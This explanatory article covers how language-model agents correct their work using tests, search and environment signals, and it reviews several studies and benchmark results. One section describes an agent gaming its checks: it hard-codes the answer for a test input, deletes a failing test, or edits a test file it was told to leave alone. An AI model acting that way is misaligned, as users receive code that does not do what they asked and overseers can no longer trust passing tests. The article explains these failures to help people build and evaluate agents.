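# Reflection grounded in tools and tests in language-model agents

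## What tool- and test-grounded reflection is

In tool- and test-grounded reflection, a language model corrects its own work using an outside check. The model drafts an answer, a tool or test checks it, and the model uses the result to work out what went wrong and try again. The check can be a program run, a suite of software tests, a web search or a signal from the environment the model is acting in. Early versions include *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023), for code; *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), for agents that retry a task after failing it; and *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), for answers that a search engine or an interpreter can check. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that almost every new system for refining a model's output relies on an external signal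 of this kind.

### Agents and unit tests

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model inside a program, called the harness, that lets it act. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, some instructions and a list of tools, such as a shell for running commands. The model either writes a final message to the user or requests a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating the cycle until the model produces a message with no tool call. One request can take hundreds of calls, and the main product is often the edited code on the user's machine rather than the final message.

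In this basic cycle, the model can stop after its first edit, and the harness then returns control to the user whether or not the code works. In test-grounded reflection, some of the tool calls in the cycle run tests, and the model reads the output before deciding what to do next.

A unit test is a short piece of code that runs one small part of a program, usually a single function, on a fixed input and compares the result with an expected value. In Python, `assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2` is a complete unit test. A suite of $K$ tests consists of $K$ pairs of an input $i_k$ and an expected output $o_k$, and a program $P$ passes when $P(i_k) = o_k$ for every pair. Most problems with test-grounded reflection arise because the suite checks only those $K$ inputs.

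### One pass through the loop

Suppose a user asks an agent for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle value of the sorted list or, when the list has an even number of elements, the mean of the two middle values. The agent drafts this:

```python
def median(values):
    ordered = sorted(values)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

Two tests are available. The first uses `[3, 1, 2]`, which sorts to 1, 2, 3. The code returns the element at position 1 (Python counts from 0), which is 2, the correct answer. The second uses `[4, 1, 3, 2]`. The code returns the element at position 2 of the sorted list, which is 3, but the expected answer is 2.5.

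The *verifier* is whatever checks the draft independently of the model's own opinion, here the interpreter running the two tests. It returns a *verdict* of pass or fail, and this draft failed. Everything else it returns is *feedback*, in this case the input `[4, 1, 3, 2]`, the expected value 2.5 and the function's actual output, 3.

The model then writes a *reflection*, a piece of text about what went wrong and what to change. A good one would run roughly as follows. The list has an even number of elements, so it has two middle values, 2 and 3, and the code returns only the upper one; for even lengths it should return their mean, and odd lengths already work. The new attempt that follows is a *repair*, because the model makes it with the failed draft, the feedback or the reflection in view:

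```python
def median(values):
    ordered = sorted(values)
    mid = len(ordered) // 2
    if len(ordered) % 2 == 0:
        return (ordered[mid - 1] + ordered[mid]) / 2
    return ordered[mid]
```

The agent runs the tests again, both pass, and the loop stops. The reflection is good because it explains the failure by a rule about all even-length lists, not just this one.

### The verifier's three jobs

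In the median example, the verifier triggered the reflection, guided the repair and determined when to stop. These three roles can be separated, and much of the confusion about self-reflection comes from treating them as one.

As a trigger, the verdict determines whether the model should revise its draft at all. When a correct draft passes, the model leaves it alone and avoids a revision that might introduce errors.

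The feedback informs the repair. If the verifier had returned only "fail", the model would have had to guess whether the fault lay in the sorting, the indexing or the handling of some unusual input. The message "expected 2.5, got 3" narrows the search a great deal, though it does not identify the cause. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can receive accurate tool output and still blame the wrong cause. For instance, a model might notice that 3 is too high by 0.5 and subtract 0.5 whenever the list has an even length, which would make both tests pass.

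When an agent stops depends partly on how its harness is set up. Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide to its coding agent Claude Code, distinguishes ordinary turns, in which the model judges when it has finished, from goal-based loops, in which the user sets a condition for stopping. Each time the model tries to stop, a separate evaluator model checks the condition and sends the agent back to work until the condition holds or a set number of turns runs out. Anthropic recommends deterministic conditions, such as a number of passing tests, presumably because judging whether code is "good enough" relies on another model's opinion, while a test count leaves little to judge. The turn limit also matters because some checks will never pass, however good the code is.

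In *blind resampling*, an agent discards a failed draft, tries again without seeing that draft or any feedback, and keeps the first attempt that passes. The loop has the same trigger and stopping rule as one with reflection, but the agent never reflects. Suppose a model writes a correct median function 60% of the time, its attempts are independent, and the tests catch every error. The chance of at least one correct attempt in $k$ tries is $1 - 0.4^k$, so two tries succeed 84% of the time and three tries about 94%. If a system that retries with reflection climbs from 60% to 84%, all of the improvement may therefore come from the test verdict and the extra attempt. The source of the gain remains unknown until someone compares the system with blind resampling using the same amount of compute.

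### Revision with no outside check

In *intrinsic self-correction*, by contrast, the model alone judges its answer and revises it. An agent that drafted the median function would receive only an instruction to review its work and fix any problems. It might notice the even-length case, or it might reject a correct function.

The best-known test of this is *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which models answered a question, reviewed their answer and then answered again. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, two rounds of this lowered accuracy from 75.9% to 74.7% for GPT-3.5 and from 95.5% to 89.0% for GPT-4. When the correct answers were used to decide when to stop, accuracy instead rose to 84.3% for GPT-3.5 and 97.5% for GPT-4. A verifier that uses the correct answer, or the tests that will score the work, is called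 an *oracle*. Here the oracle only ended the loop once an answer was right, and this was enough to turn the loss into a gain even though it gave no information about what was wrong. Users don't have such a verifier for real arithmetic problems, because if they already had the answer they wouldn't need the model.

Some simple accounting explains the reversal. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the change in accuracy from a round of revision as

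$$\Delta = (1 - A_0)\,R - A_0\,H$$

where $A_0$ is the accuracy of the first answers, $R$ is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes and $H$ is the share of right answers that it breaks. A verifier whose verdicts are always correct sets $H$ to zero, so revision can no longer lower the score. Without one, the outcome depends heavily on how good the model already was. In Zhang's experiments, revision took Llama-3.1-8B from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, with 381 wrong answers fixed and 44 right ones broken. (That starting score is low for this model, so part of the gain may come from a weak first prompt.) The 44 were 19.1% of everything it had got right. At the same two rates, a model that started at 95% would lose about 16 points. Across 82 combinations of model and task, unaided revision lowered accuracy in 39.

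The unqualified claim in the 2023 title therefore no longer holds, and newer work helps show where the exceptions are. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five more recent models on tasks chosen because a second look might plausibly help. The largest gains came on Boolean satisfiability, where the model must find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Such values are hard to find but straightforward to check. Revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average, and it made a correct answer wrong in at most 2.1% of the problems, compared with as many as 13.25% on two broader benchmarks of reasoning and expert knowledge. A plausible explanation is that on satisfiability the model carries out an explicit check in its own text, much as it could trace the median draft by hand on `[4, 1, 3, 2]` and arrive at 3, though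 an interpreter does this without slips.

Reflection within a model's reasoning, before any answer reaches the user, appears less effective. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight reasoning models and found that the share of reflections that corrected a wrong candidate answer was mostly under 2%.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) concluded in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* that self-correction works well with reliable external feedback, but that nobody had shown it working in general tasks on a prompted model's own feedback. The 2026 survey of 1,250 papers states the lesson as a design rule: "no external signal, no reliable improvement". Given the satisfiability results, the rule is somewhat too strong as a statement of fact, but it is still a sensible default for people building a loop because they usually can't tell in advance which answers a model will make worse.

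### Passing the check and doing the task

All of this assumes that the check is good. Suppose the only test is the one on `[3, 1, 2]`. The original draft passes, so nothing triggers a reflection, and the agent delivers a function that is wrong for every even-length list whose two middle values differ. This is a *false pass*, a wrong solution that the verifier accepts. Allowing more rounds would not help, because the loop ends at the first pass.

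Restoring the second test closes that gap and opens another. The agent can now write this:

```python
def median(values):
    if values == [4, 1, 3, 2]:
        return 2.5
    ordered = sorted(values)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

Both tests pass, but the fault remains. This is *gaming the check*, getting a pass without doing what the user asked. Deleting the failing test would be another example. The function that subtracts 0.5 from even-length results also passes wrongly, but because of an honest misdiagnosis. The verdict alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

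A test on a list the agent has not seen exposes both of them:

| Version of the function | `[3, 1, 2]`, expects 2 | `[4, 1, 3, 2]`, expects 2.5 | `[7, 1, 5, 3]`, expects 4 (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original draft | 2, pass | 3, fail | 5, fail |
| Subtracts 0.5 for even lengths | 2, pass | 2.5, pass | 4.5, fail |
| Special case for one input | 2, pass | 2.5, pass | 5, fail |
| Mean of the two middle values | 2, pass | 2.5, pass | 4, pass |

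The first two tests are *visible tests*, which the agent can run or read while it works. The last is a *held-out test*, which the agent never sees and is used only to judge the result. If the harness runs the held-out tests after each attempt and lets the agent retry until they pass, they become an oracle, and the final score overstates what the agent would achieve for a user who has no such tests.

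Verifiers can also make the opposite error, a *false failure*, by rejecting a correct solution. For example, a test might require `median([])` to return `None` even though the user never mentioned empty lists, and a correct function that raises an error instead would fail. In a loop, a false failure lowers the score and also makes the agent try to fix code that was already correct.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real GitHub issues from open-source Python projects (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). An agent receives the text of an issue and the project's code, and must produce a patch, a set of edits that resolves the issue. Some tests hidden from the agent then check that the patch fixes the problem, and others check that it breaks nothing else. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that some of these tests reject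 correct patches.

An agent that cannot see the scoring tests has to use the project's existing tests or its own as a verifier. *Agent-written tests*, which the agent writes during the task, can be based on the same misunderstanding as its code. For example, a model that takes the median of an even-length list to be the upper middle value may well write a test that checks for 3 on `[4, 1, 3, 2]`. The faulty draft would then pass, and a correct function, which returns 2.5, would fail.

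The standard that matters to the user is *task adherence*, which is how far the final result does what the user asked, within the limits the user set. For example, a user might ask for a median function and tell the agent not to change the test file. An agent that edits the file to pass the tests has broken that limit, even if its function is correct. Tests can check only a sample of what adherence requires. This raises a question about the task, alongside the one about the gain: when the check is weaker than the request, how often does an agent that works until the check passes deliver something the user did not ask for?

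## Running a self-debugging loop on code

The median example went through the loop once, with two convenient tests and a good reflection. A builder has to decide what to put in each prompt and when to stop retrying. The 2023 Self-Debugging paper by Chen and colleagues is still a useful starting point because it varies the parts of the loop separately and reports a score for each variant. The models it used are long obsolete, so the differences between variants matter more than the scores.

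### How Self-Debugging works

The method needs no training. The prompt holds a few worked examples of debugging, then the new problem, and the model continues the pattern. A full turn has three steps:

1. Generation: the model reads the problem description and writes a program.
2. Explanation: the model describes in words what its program does, or writes out how it would run on a sample input.
3. Feedback: a message about whether the program is correct goes into the prompt. The message can come from running tests or from the model's own judgement.

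The loop ends when the message says the program is correct, or after ten turns. Most successful runs ended within three.

Chen and colleagues compared four kinds of feedback message. The simplest is a one-sentence verdict that the program is right or wrong. Where tests exist, the harness runs them to choose the verdict, but the model doesn't see their output. The second kind, unit-test output, adds the failed test and the actual result or error message. The third is the model's own explanation of its code. This is the closest thing in the method to a reflection, although it describes what the code does, and the model still has to notice any mismatch with the task. The fourth is an execution trace, which the model writes by stepping through the program line by line. It does this without an interpreter, so the trace can be wrong.

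In one example from the paper, test output helped the model fix a bug that it failed to fix when told only that its code was wrong. The model was translating a C++ function that converts a digit character into a number by subtracting the character `'0'`, which works because C++ treats characters as numbers. Its Python translation copied the subtraction, but Python cannot subtract one string from another. The feedback contained the failed assertion and a traceback ending in a `TypeError` at that line. The model then switched to `ord`, which returns a character's numeric code.

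The loop can also run without tests. On Spider, a benchmark of questions to be answered with SQL queries, the harness ran the model's query and showed the model at most two rows of the result. The model then explained the query and compared its explanation with the question. In one worked example, the question asks for customers who have both "On Road" and "Shipped" orders, but the query joins the two conditions with OR. The mismatch is easy to see in the explanation. Adding explanations raised Codex's score from 81.3% to 84.1%, while asking it only whether its query was correct made no difference. (Codex here is the model code-davinci-002, not OpenAI's current coding agent of the same name.) The other three models gained 0.2 to 1.1 points with explanations.

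### What each part contributed

Two other benchmarks came with tests. TransCoder has 560 C++ functions to translate into Python, and MBPP has 500 short Python problems. The table gives accuracy in percent. The explanation and trace columns add an explanation or a trace, respectively, to the test output.

| Benchmark, model | First answer | Bare verdict | Test output | Output + explanation | Output + model-written trace | Best without execution |
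|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransCoder, Codex | 80.4 | 89.3 | 91.6 | 92.5 | 87.9 | 83.9 |
| TransCoder, GPT-3.5 | 89.1 | 91.6 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 92.3 | 89.1 |
| TransCoder, GPT-4 | 77.3 | 80.9 | 88.8 | 90.4 | 89.5 | 78.4 |
| MBPP, Codex | 61.4 | 68.2 | 69.4 | 69.8 | 70.8 | 66.2 |
| MBPP, GPT-3.5 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.2 | 74.2 | 72.8 | 69.2 |
| MBPP, GPT-4 | 72.8 | 78.8 | 80.6 | 80.4 | 80.2 | 76.4 |

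On TransCoder, Codex gained 12.1 points with test output and explanation. The bare verdict accounts for 8.9 of them, the test output for 2.3 and the explanation for 0.9, so about three quarters of the gain required no information about what was wrong. On the same benchmark, GPT-4 gained more from the test output (7.9 points) than from the verdict (3.6). This may be because translation errors like the character subtraction are systematic, so a model that doesn't know which line failed tends to write the same line again. On MBPP, GPT-4 got 6.0 of its 7.8 points from the verdict.

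When the model already had the test output, adding its own explanation changed the score by between −0.2 and +2.0 points. On MBPP, 0.2 points corresponds to a single benchmark problem. The MBPP comparison also slightly disadvantages explanations, because they took up so much of the prompt that only three worked examples fit instead of six. Model-written traces were less reliable. For Codex on TransCoder, adding a trace to the test output lowered accuracy from 91.6% to 87.9%, which was worse than giving the model only the verdict.

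The last column comes from runs in which the model judged its code without executing it. On TransCoder, GPT-4 reached at most 78.4% without execution and 90.4% with it, so nearly all of the gain depended on running the code. On MBPP it reached 76.4% without execution and 80.6% with it, so a little under half of the gain came from rereading alone. When Codex had to judge its own MBPP code as right or wrong, without explanation, its accuracy fell from 61.4% on its first answers to 57.6%.

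The MBPP gains are a better guide than the TransCoder gains to what a user with a few examples of correct behaviour would get, because the MBPP setup is much closer to that user's position. On TransCoder, the model is given all ten tests for each problem, and the loop runs until all ten pass. The same tests score the result, so they act as an oracle, and the score cannot reveal wrong code that passes them. MBPP has three tests per problem. The loop uses one and the other two are held out for scoring, so wrong code that passes the first test can still lower the score. The model also has to decide whether to stop after that test passes. Even the MBPP gains may overstate what such a user would get, since someone had already written a test for every task.

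The gains in the "bare verdict" column also include the benefit of up to ten more attempts. Measuring that benefit separately would require a comparison with blind resampling.

### Which errors to return, and how much

Starting from programs already known to be wrong gives a cleaner comparison of kinds of feedback. *FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this for Python, and *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of the study on 394 tasks. Each model got one attempt at a repair. In every condition the model was told that the code was wrong, and only the rest of the message differed. The table gives the share of programs repaired in the replication.

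| Feedback | Content | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Output of the failing tests | 60.4% | 66.6% |
| Simple | A fixed request to fix the wrong code | 57.5% | 62.5% |
| Compiler | Warnings from pylint, a tool that inspects code without running it | 54.1% | 55.9% |
| "Human" | Review comments written by GPT-4o-mini | 50.2% | 56.0% |

Test output raised scores by 3 to 4 points more than the fixed sentence did. For GPT-4o, the advantage came entirely from CoderEval, a benchmark drawn from real projects, where it scored 42.1% with test output and 35.7% with the fixed sentence. The fixed sentence did slightly better on HumanEval, which uses short, self-contained functions.

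The other two kinds of feedback did worse than nonspecific feedback. In one case from Dai and colleagues, the code passed too many arguments to a function. The traceback identified the mismatch, and the model fixed it. Pylint flagged some unused arguments, and the model made a partial fix. The simulated reviewer, working without the correct solution, raised other concerns about encryption keys and hashing, and the model produced a more complicated program that still contained the original error. When the reviewer had the correct solution, the average repair rate across five models rose from 48.8% to 62.9%, but that reviewer is an oracle. No human wrote feedback in either study, so the low "human" score is evidence about unverified model criticism, not about code review by people.

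The advantage of test output did not appear in a small Java experiment. Lalonde and colleagues put logic errors into 50 programs, and GPT-4o-mini repaired 43 of them with the simple message and 41 with test output, a difference well within chance. The Java tests checked only that some condition was true, so without custom messages their output gave the model little information beyond the fact that a test had failed. That may explain the result, though GPT-4o-mini had also created the errors, which may have made them unusually easy for it to repair. Assertions that print the expected and actual values would still be an easy improvement. Some repairs also stopped the program from compiling, so the harness should rebuild the program and rerun all the tests after each repair, not just the test that failed.

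Raw test output is often too long to return to the model in full. *WatchPoint* (2026), which has agents build websites, describes a filter for browser tests whose output can run to thousands of lines. The filter strips colour codes, merges repeated assertion messages, removes stack frames internal to the test framework and cuts the rest to 3,000 characters. This usually leaves 5 to 15 lines per failing test, with the expected value, the received value and the line of the test file. The order of the steps matters because cutting first could leave the model with 3,000 characters of framework internals and no assertion.

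More elaborate prompts did not clearly help either. In the Java experiment, a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning produced 42 repairs, compared with 43 for the ordinary prompt, and more than doubled the cost per successful repair.

### Final output or intermediate state

Test output shows the result of a run, which is often enough when the program crashes but less useful when it finishes and returns a wrong value. *From Guessing to Seeing* (2026) gives an example from a Java compression library, where the only message was that the test expected 10 and got 0. Logging the variables during the run showed that the loop had exited on its first pass, before the arithmetic could affect the result. The test message alone would naturally suggest an arithmetic error.

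A debugger gives access to this intermediate state, but ordinary debuggers suit people better than agents. In pdb, Python's standard debugger, a user sets a breakpoint and then steps through the program one line at a time. An agent needs a fresh model call for each of these commands. Xiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis*, built an interface called ADI that returns the record of a whole function call at once. For the faulty median draft, the record would look roughly like this:

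```text
median, call 1      called by: test_even_length
arguments           values = [4, 1, 3, 2]
line 2              ordered = sorted(values)
                    new: ordered = [1, 2, 3, 4]
line 3              return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
returned            3
```

This trace comes from the actual run, unlike the traces in Self-Debugging. ADI first runs the program and records only the sequence of function calls. When the agent picks a call, ADI runs the program again and records that call in detail. The agent can set a conditional breakpoint, move forwards or backwards between matching calls, enter a called function or return to its caller, display three levels of the call tree, and execute a statement at a chosen point. For long loops, the record keeps only the first and last iterations. On average, ADI reran the program about five times per task, which took around four seconds in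 total.

Xiang and colleagues tested three versions of the same agent on SWE-bench Verified, using Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025. The agent wrote its own script to reproduce each bug and never saw the scoring tests.

| What the agent could inspect | Issues resolved | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Final output only | 55.0% | $1.02 |
| Final output and pdb | 55.8% | $1.62 |
| Final output and ADI | 63.8% | $1.28 |

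Adding pdb raised the cost by 60 cents and resolved four more issues out of 500. The agent gave up on debugging in 53% of the tasks where it tried pdb. ADI resolved 44 more issues than final output alone. Weaker models gained less from ADI, with GPT-4o rising from 32.6% to 36.2% and Qwen3 from 29.2% to 31.4%. In a further test on 300 tasks, the baseline agent resolved 130 issues. Adding the parts of the record one by one raised this to 142 with the line-by-line trace, 145 with the arguments and 152 with the return values.

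These are single runs, but 8.8 points is a large gap. In *Pdb or Not to Be*, Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee (2026) ran each of their agents three times on the same benchmark, and the standard deviation between runs was at most 1.4 points. Their agents used two newer models, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. With a shell, agents using either model resolved 56.7% of issues. Replacing the shell with pdb lowered this to 49.6% and 40.3%, and offering both gave 58.1% and 57.9%. This agrees with the small effect of pdb that Xiang and colleagues found. It doesn't contradict their result for ADI, because Magnuson and colleagues did not test function-level records.

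It is less clear whether current frontier models need such records. In *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026) put single-line faults into short Python programs and asked agents to find them. GPT-6.1 Sol located 99.9% from the source code alone, even after the researchers had rewritten the programs to make them less familiar. Instructing it to use runtime tools multiplied its token use by 18 with no gain. The same instruction raised GPT-6 Luna's score on the rewritten programs from 96.7% to 98.8%, but multiplied its token use by 27. When the tools were optional, Luna reached 98.2% with less than twice the tokens. Agents given that choice hardly ever stepped through code, and mostly ran a short script when they wanted runtime evidence. But the typical program was around a dozen lines long, came with a precise specification and contained exactly one fault.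 The search is very different for the astropy bug that Xiang and colleagues use as their main example, which sits in a nested call inside a large scientific library.

*SWE-Doctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that runtime information still helps in large projects. Its agent runs tests that reproduce the bug under a debugger, then summarises the suspected location, how the error spread and the relevant values before writing a patch. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, its average resolution rate across five models was 8.0 to 8.9 points higher than those of two baseline agents. Removing the diagnosis stage significantly reduced the score, although part of the gain came from a wider set of reproduction tests.

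Traces are unlikely to help when the model has misunderstood the task, because an accurate record of what the program did doesn't reveal the right approach. On competitive-programming problems with a visible failing test, *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) found no real gain from a trace (28.5% with one, 27.8% without). The same study found that giving the model a single trace led to at least as many repaired tasks as giving it traces for all the failures, and used fewer tokens.

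A reasonable default is to let the agent run scripts and print values, and to make the debugger optional. Function-level records are worth trying on large codebases where failures are silent. Plain pdb access probably isn't worth much engineering time.

### How many rounds to allow

Chen and colleagues' finding that successes mostly come within three turns has held up reasonably well. Dai and colleagues gave five models three rounds of test feedback on single-function bugs from SWE-bench Verified. On average, the second round raised the share of bugs fixed by 4.9 percentage points and the third by 1.6. GPT-4o had fixed 45.6% of the bugs after one round, 51.5% after two and 53.2% after three.

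Some flattening is inevitable because each round starts with fewer unsolved problems. But GPT-4o's success rate on the remaining problems also fell, from about 11% in the second round to 3.5% in the third. Either the remaining bugs were harder or the model was stuck on a bad draft, and we can't tell which from these totals. It makes sense to start again after two or three failed repairs, since a fresh attempt takes about as much compute as another repair and doesn't build on the bad draft.

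These limits do not transfer directly to modern agents, where a "turn" is often one tool call, such as opening a file. Magnuson and colleagues allowed up to ten stretches of 50 turns, with a summary carried from one stretch to the next. Xiang and colleagues capped spending at $4 per task. For agents like these, it makes more sense to limit total spending or tokens and to count failed repairs separately.

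### The loop inside current coding agents

Self-Debugging followed a fixed procedure in which the harness ran the tests after every draft, wrote the feedback message and called the model again. Current coding agents mostly test and debug as part of their ordinary work instead. mini-SWE-agent, a small open-source agent that researchers often use as a baseline, is typical. As Guo and colleagues describe it, the agent first tries to write a test that reproduces the reported bug, then edits the code and reruns the test. It may try more cases before it submits the patch. All of this happens in a single conversation, with no separate debugging stage after a failed draft.

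The agents run tests often. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) counted an average of 8.8 test executions per task in 7,745 public records of agents working on SWE-bench. Agents run some of these tests before the first edit to reproduce the bug, and others to check a finished patch. The explanation step is now whatever text or reasoning the model produces between tool calls.

This arrangement is more flexible, since the agent can run one fast test while it works and the whole suite at the end. But the model now controls things the harness used to guarantee, such as which tests run and whether any run after the last edit, and the main test is often one the model wrote itself. A builder who wants the old guarantee has to restore it, for instance by having the harness run the full suite and return any failures whenever the agent tries to finish. The output filter belongs in the tool that runs the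 tests, so that it applies however the agent calls them.

Absorbing the loop does not help when nothing fails visibly. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) asks agents to find and fix bugs in real web applications without telling them what is wrong. The best of 15 frontier agents passed 59.0% of the 200 tasks. When the request described the bug in detail, all five agents tested passed about 96%. The main difficulty with bugs like these is noticing them, so a builder will probably gain more from checks that expose the bug than from richer feedback after a check has failed.

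## Critiquing with tools and reflecting on environment signals

Most tasks, such as answering a factual question or booking a hotel, come without a test suite, so an agent has to find its mistakes in other ways. It can search the web, run a calculation or observe how its environment responds. These checks often return information but no pass or fail result, so the model has to decide whether its draft is wrong.

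### How CRITIC works

Like Self-Debugging, CRITIC, the 2023 method of Gou and colleagues, relies on worked examples in the prompt. It has five steps:

1. Draft: the model reasons its way to an answer from memory or, for a mathematics problem, writes a short Python program.
2. Check: for a factual question, the model writes a search query and the harness returns up to 400 characters from the top Google result. The model can search up to seven times. For mathematics, the harness runs the program and returns either its result or the error message.
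3. Critique: the prompt asks what is wrong with the answer, and the model replies with the tool's output in view.
4. Revise: the model writes a new answer with the old one and the critique in view.
5. Stop: the loop ends when the critique finds nothing wrong, when the answer stays the same through two corrections in a row, or after a fixed number of rounds (three for questions, four for mathematics).

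CRITIC falls somewhere between test-grounded reflection and intrinsic self-correction. Its tools return information, such as a passage from a search engine or a number from an interpreter, and the model itself uses that information to judge whether the draft is right.

### What search and the interpreter added

The table gives ChatGPT's accuracy in percent on three sets of factual questions and three of mathematics problems. In the "no tool" column, the model generated its own evidence for the factual questions instead of searching, and critiqued its programs for the mathematics problems without the results of running them. In the last column, an oracle let the model revise only the answers that were wrong. The factual questions are scored by exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if its wording matches the reference answer.

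| Benchmark | Tool | First answer | Critique, no tool | Critique with tool | Oracle, wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ | Search | 51.8 | 55.2 | 62.0 | 69.6 |
| TriviaQA | Search | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.1 | 80.9 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 32.7 | 33.1 | 40.3 | 44.3 |
| GSM8K | Interpreter | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 83.9 |
| SVAMP | Interpreter | 82.0 | 82.0 | 83.3 | 89.0 |
| TabMWP | Interpreter | 75.0 | 87.0 | 89.0 | 94.0 |

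On AmbigNQ, ChatGPT gained 10.2 points with search and 3.4 without it. Search also added about 7 points on HotpotQA, but only 1.6 on TriviaQA, where the model could already answer most of the questions. On GSM8K, ChatGPT gained 5.7 points with the interpreter, but 4.5 of those came from rereading the program. The interpreter added between 1.2 and 2.0 points on every mathematics benchmark.

Search helps more than an interpreter because it can contradict the draft. If a model gives the wrong birthplace for a novelist, a passage naming the right one exposes the error. An interpreter mostly just reports the result of the program as written, even if the program doesn't match the problem. Suppose a baker has 12 loaves, sells 5 and bakes 3 more, but the model's program only subtracts 5 from 12. It runs without error and returns 7, which is plausible, so nothing in the output shows that the program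 left out the 3 new loaves.

In Gou and colleagues' error analysis, ChatGPT's programs got 363 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems wrong at first. In 281 of these, the fault was in the reasoning, such as a misread question or an omitted condition. Another 61 programs returned an unreasonable answer, such as a negative quantity, and only 21 failed with an error. Repairing all 21 would have raised accuracy by just 1.6 percentage points. Revision fixed 57% of the unreasonable outputs but only 27% of the reasoning errors. Altogether, it fixed 117 programs and broke 41 that had been right.

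Search also helps the model judge its own answers. ChatGPT judged its HotpotQA answers correctly 54.0% of the time unaided and 76.5% of the time when it critiqued them with search. That is still far from reliable, which helps explain why the oracle column is several points higher in every row.

Some of the benefit might come from simply having search, rather than from using it to check a draft. ReAct, an agent method in which the model searches while it works out its answer, scored 39.1% on HotpotQA, almost as much as CRITIC. But it scored 52.0% on AmbigNQ, 10 points less than answering first and checking afterwards, and on TriviaQA it did worse than the unaided first answer.

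Gou and colleagues also compared the oracle condition with blind resampling, in which the scoring metric picked the best of several fresh answers. With ChatGPT, critiquing scored clearly higher on AmbigNQ (69.6% against 60.9%) and slightly higher on HotpotQA, but resampling scored higher on TriviaQA (82.0% against 80.9%). The fresh attempts had no access to search, so even on AmbigNQ the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the critique rather than from the facts that search retrieved.

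Revision can also lower accuracy when a tool is available. On SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic problems, text-davinci-003 fell from 84.0% to 80.7% after revision, both with and without the interpreter. With the oracle it rose to 91.0%, so revision corrected about 7 percentage points of wrong answers. If it corrected as many without the oracle, it must also have made about 10 percentage points of right answers wrong.

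In CRITIC's third application, the tool did return a verdict. The Perspective API, a Google service, scored text for toxicity, and the loop continued until the score fell below 10%. The share of prompts for which ChatGPT produced toxic text fell from 19.2% to 4.0% with the API, but rose to 22.3% when the model had to estimate the scores itself. The same API graded the final text, so it acted as an oracle, and these figures are weak evidence of how a human reader would rate the result.

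### Reflexion: starting again with a memory

CRITIC revises an answer. An agent that acts in an environment can't always do that, because its earlier actions have already changed things. Reflexion, which Shinn and colleagues also introduced in 2023, starts the whole task again and carries forward a written lesson. It has four parts:

- The actor is a model that attempts the task and leaves a record of its actions and what it observed.
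- The evaluator scores the attempt. It can be a grader with the answer, a hand-written rule or another model, or, for programming, tests that the model writes itself.
- The self-reflection model reads the record and the score, then writes what went wrong and what to do next time.
- The memory keeps the last one to three reflections and adds them to the actor's next prompt.

The environment then resets and the actor tries again, until the evaluator accepts an attempt or the trials run out.

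ALFWorld is a text simulation of household tasks, such as putting a chilled tomato on a counter. The simulator reports when a task is complete but gives no sign that an attempt is failing. Shinn and colleagues therefore triggered reflection when the agent repeated an action and received the same response for more than three cycles, or took more than 30 actions. This signal comes from the agent's own behaviour and needs no answer key, so developers could use it almost anywhere. Resets between attempts and completion messages are harder to find outside a simulator.

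With this rule, the agent solved 130 of the 134 tasks over 12 trials. The baseline had the same trigger and resets but wrote no reflections, so it was close to blind resampling. The baseline stopped improving after six or seven trials, and Reflexion finished 22 points ahead. This is better evidence for reflection than most early studies offer, because the extra attempts alone can't explain the difference.

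It is less clear which part of the reflections helped. In one example, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It found both on desk 1, picked up the mug, walked to desk 2 and tried to use the lamp there. In its reflection, it wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and noted that the lamp was on desk 1. On the next trial it went straight to desk 1, picked up the mug and switched on the lamp. It again took the mug first, so the order had not been the problem. The useful part was the lamp's location, and a plain list of where things were might have worked just as well.

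HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia pages. The feedback signal was an oracle, since each attempt was graded by exact match against the reference answer. On 100 questions, GPT-4's accuracy with Wikipedia access rose from 39% to 51%. In a separate test that supplied the relevant text, adding a reflection to the prompt raised accuracy 8 points above including only the previous attempt.

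Reflexion's baselines solved none of their failed HotpotQA questions on later tries, even with random sampling, which would be surprising if the attempts were close to independent. Grading may partly explain this. When Gou and colleagues checked a sample of HotpotQA failures by hand, they found that 29% of the first answers marked wrong were correct, but either the wording differed from the reference or the reference was faulty. An agent can repeat such an answer and fail every time. A reflection that prompts it to reword the answer might produce a match, so some of Reflexion's gain could come from rewording.

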